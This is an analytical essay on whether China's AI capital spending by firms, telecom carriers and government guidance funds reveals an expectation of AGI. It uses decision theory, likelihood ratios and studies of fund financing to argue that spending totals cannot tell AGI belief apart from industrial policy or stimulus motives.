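# Telling AGI expectations apart from industrial policy and stimulus in Chinese AI spending

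## Who pays for Chinese AI and what expecting AGI would mean

Chinese technology companies, state-owned telecom operators and governments at several levels are putting large sums into artificial intelligence, much of it into data centres and the chips inside them. They do not all hold the same belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and most of the people who approve the spending have other reasons to approve it. Total spending is therefore an unreliable measure of whether China expects AGI, though some analysts use it as one.

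Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Most AI capex buys compute, the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. A frontier lab is a company, or a unit inside one, that trains the most capable general models; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are Chinese examples. Not all compute goes to training such models, since cloud companies also need chips to run finished models for customers. Sources set different thresholds for AGI. The definition above is close to the one in *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

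### Three beliefs in one phrase

Here, "AGI expectation" refers only to all three beliefs that matter together for budgets, which are that AGI is possible, near and decisive. "Near" means likely within a planning horizon, which for a Chinese ministry is often the five-year plan, now running to 2030. "Decisive" means that the consequences would be so large that a country arriving late would suffer greatly.

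Anyone who thinks AGI is near must also think it possible, but otherwise the beliefs that AGI is possible, near and decisive can be held separately. A science ministry that thinks AGI is possible but forty years off has reason to fund basic research but not to rush a data centre. A planner might think AGI is near but not decisive, expecting a general technology like electricity whose gains go to whoever applies it most widely. That planner would pay for adoption in factories and hospitals and worry less about being first. A leader could also think AGI would be decisive but doubt that it is coming soon, and hedge modestly by keeping a few good labs alive and securing some chips. Only the three beliefs together justify a crash programme, in which a government accepts large losses elsewhere to reach AGI early.

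Who holds the belief also matters. According to Brookings, Chinese AI companies talk about AGI as a historical turning point less than American ones do, though DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive are among the exceptions. So the head of a company may fully believe in it even if the officials who approve the company's data centre don't believe in it at all.

### The payers and what each controls

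The Communist Party's central leaders have more control over priorities than over cash. The AI Plus action plan of August 2025, for instance, calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Analysts at MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, call these figures aspirational and cite observers who see them as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, from the policy institute RAND, describes a wider shift in which the Party-state relies less on direct spending and more on mandates, targeted credit, tax incentives and state investment funds, which spreads the cost across firms and institutions and spares the public budget.

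Among the ministries below the leaders, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, manages the lists of large projects and connects them with lenders. The NDRC (2026) reports that at a meeting in September 2026, one of its deputy directors pressed ministries and localities to draw up their project lists faster and share them with financial institutions. Two weeks earlier, the commission had set up a mechanism to coordinate grid operators, telecom companies and suppliers of computing power, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes the plan for the communications sector. According to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026), the current plan has a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power, where one EFLOPS is a quintillion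 calculations a second. The 3.8 trillion yuan is a planning figure for the whole sector over five years, not money the ministry itself holds.

Local governments control much of what a data centre needs besides chips, including land, access to power, quick permits, and tax breaks. Cheng (2025), a study of the Chinese state as investor, regulator and customer of AI firms, found that local governments bring those firms into line with central goals mainly through financial support rather than commands. Local governments also often manage the state's venture capital funds. Central and local funds together put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research brief, though AI was only one of those industries. Central planners do not always welcome local spending on AI. Kendra Schaefer, in *Forum*,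 a collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan, points to provisions meant to stop local officials from wasting capital on ill-considered data centres.

The three state telecom carriers are spending more on AI from their own capital budgets, even as those budgets shrink. Ning reported in *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* that China Mobile would cut its total capital spending by 9.5% in 2026, to 136.6 billion yuan, while raising spending on computing networks by 62.4%, to 37.8 billion. China Unicom planned to put about 35% of its roughly 50 billion yuan budget into computing. China Telecom is cutting its total to 73 billion yuan while sharply raising spending on AI computing, which Caixin Global (2026) connected to the carrier's stagnating growth. Stagnating growth gives a company an ordinary commercial reason to look for new business.

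The largest payers are private internet companies: ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. They decide how much to spend and earn most of the money themselves. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing capex of up to $70 billion for 2026 and meant to cover much of it from its roughly $50 billion of 2025 profit. Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top American companies abroad, an ambition that doesn't require any view on AGI.

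Four motives other than AGI expectations could lead these payers to make the same purchases. Guidance funds, state-sponsored funds that use public money to attract other capital to priority industries, have to invest in some priority industry, and AI is one. Local officials have a promotion incentive because they expect career rewards for visible results on goals their superiors value. A weak economy gives governments a reason for stimulus, meaning spending to raise demand, investment and employment. Self-sufficiency, the goal of making chips and other key technology at home so that foreign sanctions cannot cut off supply, requires heavy spending regardless of beliefs about AGI.

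### How much money, and how firm the figure is

The most detailed recent estimate is *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by Rhodium Group, a New York research firm. Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright surveyed 13 companies: the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state carriers; the frontier labs Zhipu and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators. They project that AI capex will rise 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and will exceed 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027. They put the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American one, which they estimate at around $800 billion for 2026.

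The label "13 firms" does not quite fit the projected total, which must include spending from outside the survey. Tian and Wright name ByteDance's enlarged spending plan as the biggest single contributor to this year's growth, but ByteDance is not among the 13. Its spending ceiling of $70 billion is about 470 billion yuan at Rhodium's exchange rate. If ByteDance spent that much, all of it on AI, one private company would account for half of the projected total.

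*Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026), by the rating agency Moody's, provides a check on Rhodium's figures. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres. According to the summary in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Moody's figures are very close to Rhodium's for 2025 and 2026 but lower after that.

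| | Rhodium Group | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | AI capex of internet companies, carriers, Huawei, labs and data-centre operators | All capex of leading technology companies |
| 2025 | about $68 billion (implied by its growth rate) | $65 billion |
| 2026 | $139 billion | about $140 billion |
| 2027 | $193 billion | $165 billion |
| US spending, 2026 | about $800 billion | more than $785 billion |

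This agreement is partly luck, because two differences in what Moody's counts happen to cancel out. It includes capital spending unrelated to AI, which raises its total, but evidently leaves out the state carriers, whose combined capital budgets would alone equal more than half of its 2025 figure. Still, two teams counting differently both arrived at about $140 billion, and at American spending of about six times the Chinese, so the order of magnitude seems reliable. The ratio is less certain. An earlier Rhodium estimate put American companies' spending on data centres at about ten times that of Chinese companies in 2025. It is cited in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a weekly review from the Bank of Finland's research institute.

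A comparison in dollars also understates what the Chinese companies get for their money. Land, construction and labour cost less in China, and local governments cover part of the bill through subsidies and tax breaks. The United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, less than twice China's 28, according to International Energy Agency figures that Caixin Global took from the Moody's report. These figures cover the power supply of every kind of data centre and don't measure the quality of the chips inside.

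### Where the companies find the money

The companies have been paying out of profits, new shares and bank loans, but their profits no longer cover the spending. Rhodium Group calculated that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies in the same position sold bonds, but Tian and Wright found that the Chinese companies rely on equity and bank loans and had not yet turned to the bond market. That may already be changing. In September 2026, TMTPost's *中国最有钱的几大公司，突然拼命借钱* ("China's richest companies are suddenly borrowing all they can") reported a Tencent bond issue, a sale of new Alibaba shares and a $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance from nearly 30 banks.

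According to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Spending that far ahead of income requires some belief about the future. The companies could believe in AGI, or they could equally believe that AI services will be a large market and that whoever holds back now will lose it to a rival. Their accounts would look the same either way.

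### Why the total is not a state budget

The state carriers account for a small part of the 932 billion yuan. China Mobile's and China Unicom's computing budgets total about 55 billion yuan. Adding China Telecom's entire capital budget, which certainly overstates its computing spending, brings the total for the three to 128 billion, or 14% of the 932 billion. The true share is probably nearer a tenth. National statistics are consistent with a small share for the carriers. Total investment in China fell in the first seven months of 2026, while investment in information services and chips rose sharply, and BOFIT attributes that growth mainly to the data centres of large online companies.

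Rhodium's total comes from a survey of companies, so it leaves out money that governments spend directly, which one estimate made the larger part of the spending. In June 2025, Bank of America forecast 600–700 billion yuan of AI capex for that year, with up to 400 billion from government and only up to 172 billion from the big internet companies, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). The government figure is harder to dismiss than the one for the internet companies, which looks far too low in hindsight. Moody's later put the 2025 capex of leading technology firms at $65 billion, well over twice as much, though some of that may have had nothing to do with AI.

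In June 2026 Bloomberg described a plan, still under discussion, for a national data-centre network costing 2 trillion yuan over five years. Sovereign debt and state funds would pay for most of it, according to the version in The Edge Singapore. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had announced the same total in January 2025, and called it peanuts beside American spending. Spread evenly, the plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year. If the state pays all of that, none of it overlaps with the state carriers' budgets, and the carriers spend their full 128 billion yuan, the state's share of the enlarged total is about 40%. Each of these assumptions raises the estimate, so companies outside the state carriers very probably pay for most of Chinese AI investment in 2026. The NDRC's spokesperson likewise said in July, when announcing a larger figure of 4 trillion yuan for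 computing networks, that computing power relies mainly on investment by enterprises (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026).

Where state money goes may be more informative than how much of it there is. Tian and Wright of Rhodium judge that state-led investment, even if it becomes more aggressive, will probably stay focused on chips rather than frontier labs. There is some evidence against this. China Daily reported that state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai, along with China Mobile, have bought into Moonshot. WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces corporate ownership, found that eighteen government bodies hold a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company, while the founder holds 51.8%. But the latest round of the state's main chip fund alone was 344 billion yuan, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The state is buying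 minority stakes in labs while financing a whole chip industry, so Tian and Wright's judgement holds up for now. It does not settle what central leaders believe about AGI, because a leader convinced that AGI was near might also start with chips, which the labs are short of.

The state also influences how private money is spent. Officials steer private firms through regulation, Party organisations inside the companies and small state shareholdings, according to RAND, and the loans come from a banking system that China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* calls state-directed. Foreign governments influence spending too. After Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres in November 2026, Tencent began to consider moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, according to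 *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Chinese chipmakers may gain billions of dollars in orders from such decisions even if nobody in Beijing or at Tencent has changed their mind about AGI.

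## Why the same spending can come from different motives

Inferring a belief in AGI from a capital budget is an example of what economists call revealed preference, which means working out what people must want or expect from what they choose. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies this method to American AI spending. It starts from the capital budgets of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to about $380 billion in 2025. It assumes that these companies maximise their value and that the last dollar invested just breaks even. Under these assumptions, the investment forecast for 2027 makes sense only if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive.

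Even then, budgets are weaker evidence of expectations than they seem. The scenarios that Wachter and Wachter consider consistent with industry forecasts add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030, depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow. Inferring a forecast from a budget also depends mostly on the value that spenders are assumed to expect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call the investment of the big American firms an implicit forecast of AGI, but they also give reasons to distrust it. A firm may spend because losing to a rival would be catastrophic, without believing that AGI is close. A few very rich companies may also have few other attractive investments. Chinese spenders can have both of these reasons, and they also have reasons that come from guidance funds, promotion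 incentives, stimulus and the goal of self-sufficiency.

### The spending equation

Suppose that a ministry, a city or a company is deciding how much compute to buy. It puts the first chips to their best use, so each further batch is worth a little less than the one before, and it stops when the next batch is worth only what it costs. At that point

p·A + m = c

where p is the probability that the spender gives to AGI within its planning horizon, A is the value of the last batch if AGI comes, m is the value of that batch for all other reasons, and c is its cost. Roughly, p measures how near the spender thinks AGI is, and A how decisive.

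In a hypothetical example where c is 100 million yuan, three spenders with very different beliefs stop buying at the same point.

| | p | A | p·A | m | Value of the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hedger | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Sceptic | 0 | any | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The sceptic can have an ordinary reason to spend. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as focused on spreading AI through every level of the domestic economy in forms they can monitor and steer. An official with only that aim could easily value the last batch at 100.

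Economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two or more explanations predict the same observed behaviour. More accurate figures don't help tell the explanations apart. Rhodium Group's estimate of 932 billion yuan for 2026, for example, would fit all three rows of the table even if it were exact.

A small budget is evidence against a belief in AGI only if the buyer can get as many chips as it wants. For such a buyer, the equation limits how probable it can think AGI is. If m can't fall below zero, then p·A can't exceed 100, so a spender for whom A is 1,000 can't put the probability of AGI above 10%. China's build-out is about a sixth of America's, but American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Some of them may have to stop while the next batch of chips is still worth far more to them than it costs. A modest budget may therefore result from a shortage of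 chips, in which case it is little evidence for or against a belief in AGI.

### Probability and stakes

Knowing m exactly would still not reveal p. The believer in the table has p = 0.10 and A = 1,000, but p = 0.5 with A = 200 gives the same 100, and so does p = 0.01 with A = 10,000. Governments with these different beliefs would place identical chip orders. One with the 50% belief expects a useful technology fairly soon, while one with the 1% belief is insuring against something it thinks very unlikely but that would decide the balance of power. The fear of a rival's victory that Sarma and colleagues describe could produce heavy spending through a low p and an enormous A.

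Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a way the world might turn out, not a government. The standard way to find out someone's probabilities is to watch how they bet, but this works only if money is worth as much to them in one outcome as in the other. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She would value extra money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery reflect both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would value the winnings.

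An earlier version, Tsakas (2023), gives numbers for the example. The wife can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed, for a premium of $10,000, and she is indifferent to buying it. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies a 25% chance. Her insurance decision is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which probability she believes.

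The general proof starts with any probabilities and values that fit a person's choices. It replaces the probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and multiplies the value of each outcome by the old probability divided by the new one. Each product of probability and value stays the same, so the person would make the same choices from every possible menu. Even a complete record of those choices would fit both descriptions. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) sets out the two-state version, which applies if AGI either comes or doesn't.

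Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better turned up. That is reasonable in many everyday settings, because a dollar is worth about the same whether or not it rains. Compute is close to the worst case, because people buy it for AGI on the grounds that it would be worth far more if AGI came. Theorists disagree about how hard the problem is. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) sets out a general strategy for identifying beliefs in spite of it. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) rejects the common view that a solution exists only where decision-makers can influence the outcome themselves. But even a solution that works in theory needs suitable data, and a budget total provides only a single number.

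Economists who study real choices have run into the same difficulty. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that choices alone usually fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two preferences (selfish or fair) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types who do so because they expect the other player to reject a smaller offer.

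Another of Manski's examples is closer to the Chinese case. Economists who study why young people go to college have to make assumptions about what students expect to earn. Manski showed that if researchers assume students consider their own ability when forming those expectations, and the students don't, the researchers may wrongly conclude that students don't care about earnings. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that Chinese officials share American labs' timelines might see moderate spending and conclude that the officials are indifferent to AGI, when they may care about it a great deal but expect it later.

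Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, as economists have increasingly done in surveys since the early 1990s. He applied it to topics such as job loss and future income, where most respondents have little reason to mislead an interviewer. A senior Chinese official would have several reasons to give a misleading answer about the chance of AGI by 2030.

### Weighing evidence by how well it discriminates

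No single purchase can prove a motive, but evidence favors one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if an explanation is true by its probability if the explanation is false. Multiplying the explanation's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds.

Suppose an analyst starts by giving a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that China's central leaders expect AGI, meaning that they think it possible, near and decisive. The analyst then learns of a large national data-centre programme. Leaders who expect AGI would approve one with a probability of, say, 0.9. Leaders who don't expect it would approve one with a probability of, say, 0.8, for the sake of growth, chips or industrial policy. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.1, and multiplying the odds by it raises the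 analyst's estimate from 20% to 22%.

Now suppose the analyst instead learns of a state-run project to train a frontier model, with chips and researchers pooled under a central body. Many leaders who expect AGI would still leave the training to private labs, so their probability of starting such a project is perhaps 0.4. Leaders who don't expect AGI would have little reason to pay for one, so even 0.05 seems high for them. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the probability that leaders expect AGI from 20% to 67%.

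| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Probability if leaders expect AGI | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data-centre programme | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| State-run frontier training project | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |
| No such training project | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 14% |

The absence of a training project also lowers the belief, to about 14%. This evidence is weaker because a leadership that expected AGI might well do without such a project.

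Adding more data centres doesn't make up for their low ratio. It would take 18 independent data-centre programmes to shift the analyst's view as much as one training project, and the programmes wouldn't be independent. When a dozen provinces build computing centres in response to one central plan, the analyst learns about the plan from the first, and the other eleven add almost no evidence about what the leaders believe.

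The weakest number in the example is the 0.05 probability that leaders who don't expect AGI would start a training project. Governments sometimes build national champions for prestige, or because a rival has one. If the probability were 0.2, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2 and the analyst would end up at 33% instead of 67%. Anyone who relies on such a project as evidence therefore has to argue mainly about what leaders who don't expect AGI would do, though debates about Chinese intentions usually concentrate on leaders who do expect it.

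*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986, gives intelligence analysts similar advice. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends listing all the plausible explanations and asking how probable each item of evidence would be under each of them. He calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to choose among the explanations. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is, because many illnesses cause a fever. Similarly, high AI spending shows that somebody wants compute but does little to show why.

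Heuer observed that people settle on a favourite explanation, find plenty of evidence consistent with it, and don't notice that most of the same evidence fits the alternatives. Someone convinced that Beijing is racing for AGI and someone convinced that the spending is all stimulus can both point to new data centres every month. Heuer recommended discarding evidence that fits every explanation and looking for evidence that would count against one. According to Dhami (2019), the intelligence community adopted structured methods like Heuer's to help its analysts avoid this kind of bias.

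He also asked analysts to think about why something is missing. It may not have happened, it may be hard to observe, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. This weakens the last row of the table. If China could keep a state-run training project secret half the time, seeing no project would lower the analyst's belief to only 17%, instead of 14%.

### When either motive would have been enough

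The same leader can expect AGI, want stimulus and worry about sanctions when approving a single budget. The example simplifies this by distinguishing leaders only by whether they expect AGI. When a leader has several motives, there is often no definite share of the spending that belongs to each.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a computing centre that costs 100. The centre is worth 120 to the city because its leaders expect AGI, and another 110 because it would create work in a weak economy. Either motive is enough to justify the centre, so the city would still build it if one were removed. Each motive's share of the spending is therefore zero if it is measured as the spending that would disappear without that motive, and 100% if it is measured as the spending that motive could have justified alone. An analyst could divide the credit 52 to 48, in proportion to the two values,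 but that split is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't describe anything the city did or would do.

Attributing the spending is just as hard in the opposite case, where the city builds only because it has both motives. If each is worth 60, removing either would stop the whole project, so all of the spending can be attributed to each motive.

The hedger's 20 and 80 apply only to the last batch, so even they don't mean that AGI explains a fifth of its spending. Without any thought of AGI, the hedger would cut back until the remaining compute was worth its cost for other reasons. That cut would be small, and AGI would account for very little of the spending, if the other uses lose value quickly as chips are added, but it could be large if they lose value slowly.

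A better question, and one that can be answered at least in principle, is how much a particular spender would cut if one motive disappeared and the others stayed. The cuts for different motives don't have to add up to 100% of the spending, though people who make claims like "a third of Chinese AI spending is about AGI" usually assume that they do.

### Whose probability it is

The equation has a single p, but Chinese AI spending comes from thousands of people who may each have a different one. Allison (1968) made the classic version of this objection about Soviet military spending in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was paying for an expensive missile-defence system while it seemed to be seeking better relations with the United States. The *New York Times* and the American president both wondered what objective could explain both. Allison pointed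 out that this question only arises for someone who already thinks of a government as a single person with consistent aims.

He offered two other models. In the first, much of what a government does is the product of its organisations' routines. The second, bureaucratic politics, concerns the people at the top of those organisations, who bargain with each other because they have different responsibilities and different views of the national interest. Sometimes one group wins, but more often the groups push for different things and the result is "distinct from what anyone intended".

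One of Allison's examples shows how misleading it can be to treat a government as a single mind. On October 4, 1962, American officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected there were Soviet missiles. The successful flight took place ten days later. In Allison's account, the State Department was pressing for less risky options, while the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly. An observer who treated the United States as one person might look instead for a strategic reason for the delay.

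A Chinese computing centre could be built even if none of its funders expected AGI. Suppose it costs 100 and its three funders all put the probability of AGI at zero. A city contributes 30 in land and tax breaks because its party secretary wants something to show superiors. A state carrier pays 40 because its phone business has stopped growing, and a guidance fund adds 30 because it must invest in a priority industry. None of them would have paid the full 100, so the centre can be built without anyone judging it worth its full cost. The founder of the lab that rents the chips may think AGI is five years away, but that belief played no part in funding the centre. Averaging the probabilities of everyone involved would give a figure that none of them holds.

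Allison conceded the main limit of this objection when he called the single-actor view a productive shorthand for many purposes. The view works best when a small group makes a decision itself, as President Kennedy's advisers did in the missile crisis. A state-run frontier training project would probably need such a decision from China's central leaders, because no province or carrier could pool the country's chips and researchers by itself. This is another reason to treat such a project as better evidence of the leaders' beliefs than any number of provincial computing centres.

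### What a change in one motive can reveal

The believer, the hedger and the sceptic spend the same amount while conditions stay the same, but an observer could tell them apart by how their budgets respond to either of two events. Suppose first that all their reasons for buying compute other than AGI disappear. The last batch is still worth 100 to the believer, but only 20 to the hedger and nothing to the sceptic, so those two cut back. Suppose instead that a new model doubles everyone's p. The last batch is now worth 200 to the believer and 120 to the hedger, who both buy more, while the sceptic still values it at 100 and keeps the same budget.

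The best reply to the pessimism of the argument so far is to look for an event that changes one cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Economists routinely use this method, and they call the condition the exclusion restriction. It gives partial answers. The doubling of p, for example, shows that the believer cares about AGI, but it doesn't separate the believer's p from its A, because a rise in p of 10 percentage points with A at 1,000 and a rise of one point with A at 10,000 both add 100 to the value of the last batch.

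Tsakas has a way to separate even those, at least in theory. In his example, the paralysed husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. His wife cares very much whether he recovers. But once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which of the two he got, so her bets on that question reflect what she believes. Suppose they show that she thinks the probability that he had the drug is 60% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Given the even odds of the trial, those figures fit only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 50%. She must then give him a 40% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is her belief about his prospects without the drug. To do this for Chinese leaders, an analyst would need to find something they visibly bet on that matters to them only through its connection with AGI, and there is no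 obvious candidate.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) applies the more modest approach to financial markets. It examines American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. This is fairly good evidence that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because government bonds have no direct connection with AI companies.

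The investors' beliefs are much less clear. In the simplest economic models, people save less if they expect AI to make them much richer or fear that it will kill everyone, and this pushes yields up. The falls in yields could mean that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or that they thought an extreme outcome less likely. They could also mean that AI gains go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, or that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. China's central plans, which come out every five years, provide less evidence than the 30 events and daily market prices they had.

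Chinese data also contain few events that change only one motive. Washington's restriction on Chinese use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres strengthened the motive of self-sufficiency, but it also made compute scarcer and more expensive, which changes c, and it may have led some people in Beijing to think that Chinese labs will take longer to reach AGI, which changes p. A local slump comes closer to isolating one motive. If one province's property market collapses and its neighbour's doesn't, the need for stimulus differs between them while the central leaders' view of AGI is the same for both. But the slump also cuts the province's income from land sales, so a city government that badly wants to build a computing centre may no longer be able to pay for it.

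## How government guidance funds move money into AI

A city government that has lost its income from land sales may still be able to invest in AI through a guidance fund, because other investors supply most of the money. None of the participants has to believe in AGI. The city chooses a sector from the national priorities, a fund manager looks for companies in it, and banks and state firms contribute because the government has already committed itself.

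### From a city's budget to an AI company

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on hundreds of Chinese documents to describe how these funds usually work. A government agency creates a fund, sets a fundraising target and pays part of it from the budget. It seeks the rest, typically 70–80%, from outside investors, whose contributions officials call "social capital". A general partner runs the fund and chooses the investments, while the limited partners supply the capital and share the gains and losses. Many governments add another layer by putting their money into a parent fund that buys stakes in several sub-funds. Each sub-fund then raises matching capital of its own before it buys shares in companies.

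Suppose a city pays 1 billion yuan into a parent fund, which uses it to buy 25% of a 4 billion yuan AI sub-fund. The sub-fund's manager raises the other 3 billion from a state bank, a state-owned company and a few private investors. In return for its money, the city sets a local reinvestment rule that requires the manager to put 1.5 times the city's contribution, or 1.5 billion yuan, into local projects. The other 2.5 billion can go anywhere in China. If the manager complies, local projects receive 500 million yuan more than the city paid in, and the city still owns a quarter of the sub-fund.

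Other rules require a fund to invest a set share of all its money locally. According to Luong and colleagues, a consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many had to invest 50% locally and some only 40%, down from the 70% that had been normal a few years earlier. In the example, a 70% rule would require 2.8 billion yuan of local investment, and a 40% rule would require 1.6 billion.

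The rule affects what the manager buys. If the city's AI companies can use only 500 million yuan, the manager has to find another 1 billion yuan of local projects that pass as AI, or persuade companies from elsewhere to move in. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm as saying that many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, and that some managers bought companies that barely met the eligibility rules. All 1.5 billion yuan would still count as AI investment in the statistics.

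In January 2026 Shanghai's three parent funds chose 17 sub-funds from 53 applicants, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The parent funds plan to put in 4.71 billion yuan, and the sub-funds have a combined size of 22.89 billion, so other investors would put in almost four yuan for each yuan from a parent fund. Six of the sub-funds are for AI, seven for biomedicine and four for chips, which is roughly the mix officials would produce if they were working through a list of priority industries.

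Social capital often comes from the state. The limited partners include many state-owned companies and state banks, and in four provincial funds in Shandong, the government and provincial state firms supplied 80.5% of the money. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues said state investors like guidance funds because they can attribute losses to following policy, whereas they have to answer for losses in an ordinary commercial fund.

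Governments may also give up some of their own return or absorb other investors' losses. If the city covered losses first and the 4 billion yuan fund lost 800 million, the other investors would lose nothing. Their 3 billion yuan would then be evidence that they trusted the city's promise, but little evidence of how they viewed AI.

The layers also make it easy to count money twice. Adding the parent fund's 1 billion yuan to the sub-fund's 4 billion gives 5 billion, but the 4 billion already includes the parent fund's money. If a state telecom carrier put up some of the matching capital, that money would appear in both the sub-fund's total and the carrier's accounts.

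Governments limit fund managers' freedom to choose investments. In 29% of guidance funds, government finance or asset-supervision departments had the final say over investments, and in 25% they had seats on the investment committee, according to a 2019 report by the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO, quoted by Luong and colleagues. The NDRC's 2018 evaluation criteria give half of the weight to policy performance, which covers how much outside capital a fund attracts and whether it steers that capital into priority sectors. A manager can therefore score well by investing in AI companies simply because AI is a priority.

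### How a budget reform turned subsidies into funds

Chinese cities used to attract industry largely with subsidies. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, trace the move towards funds to a change in the Budget Law that had nothing to do with AI. The National People's Congress amended the law in August 2014. From January 2015, governments had to put all their revenue and spending into the budget, and local governments could borrow only for public-interest capital projects and limited repayment of old debt. In December 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, also stopped local governments from setting their own subsidy rates.

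Local officials still had growth targets to meet, and their promotions partly depended on meeting them. They could still buy shares in companies, which also brought in outside money. Wuhan's government announced in 2015 that money for industrial development should go into equity investments rather than subsidies.

If the reform caused the shift, the cities that had relied most on subsidies should have turned to funds most. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing each city's subsidy intensity, meaning its subsidies to industrial firms in 2011–2013 relative to the size of its economy, with its annual number of state-backed venture investments from 2009 to 2021. They used a database of 415,662 Chinese venture deals, of which 107,109 involved government money. Before the reform, state-backed investments followed similar trends in cities with high and low subsidy intensity. Afterwards, 1%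 higher subsidy intensity was associated with 0.38% more state-backed investments. By that estimate, a city that had subsidised twice as heavily as another had about 30% more state-backed investments than it would otherwise have had.

This is good evidence that the Budget Law drove some of the shift. The size of the effect is less certain because, as Luong and colleagues note, the central government was also promoting guidance funds in these years and local bureaucrats were copying each other. However, when Cheng and colleagues reran their analysis with controls for a national programme for emerging industries and for separate trends in each province, the result for state-backed investments barely changed.

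The reform also appears to have increased private venture investment, by 0.35% for each 1% of subsidy intensity. State-backed investments grew nearly twice as much in rounds that a private fund joined as in rounds without one. A rule about local debt and subsidies led to more state and private venture capital, some of which went to AI companies. An analyst who looked only at AI would see state equity investment rising from 2015 and might wrongly conclude that officials in Beijing had changed their view of the technology that year.

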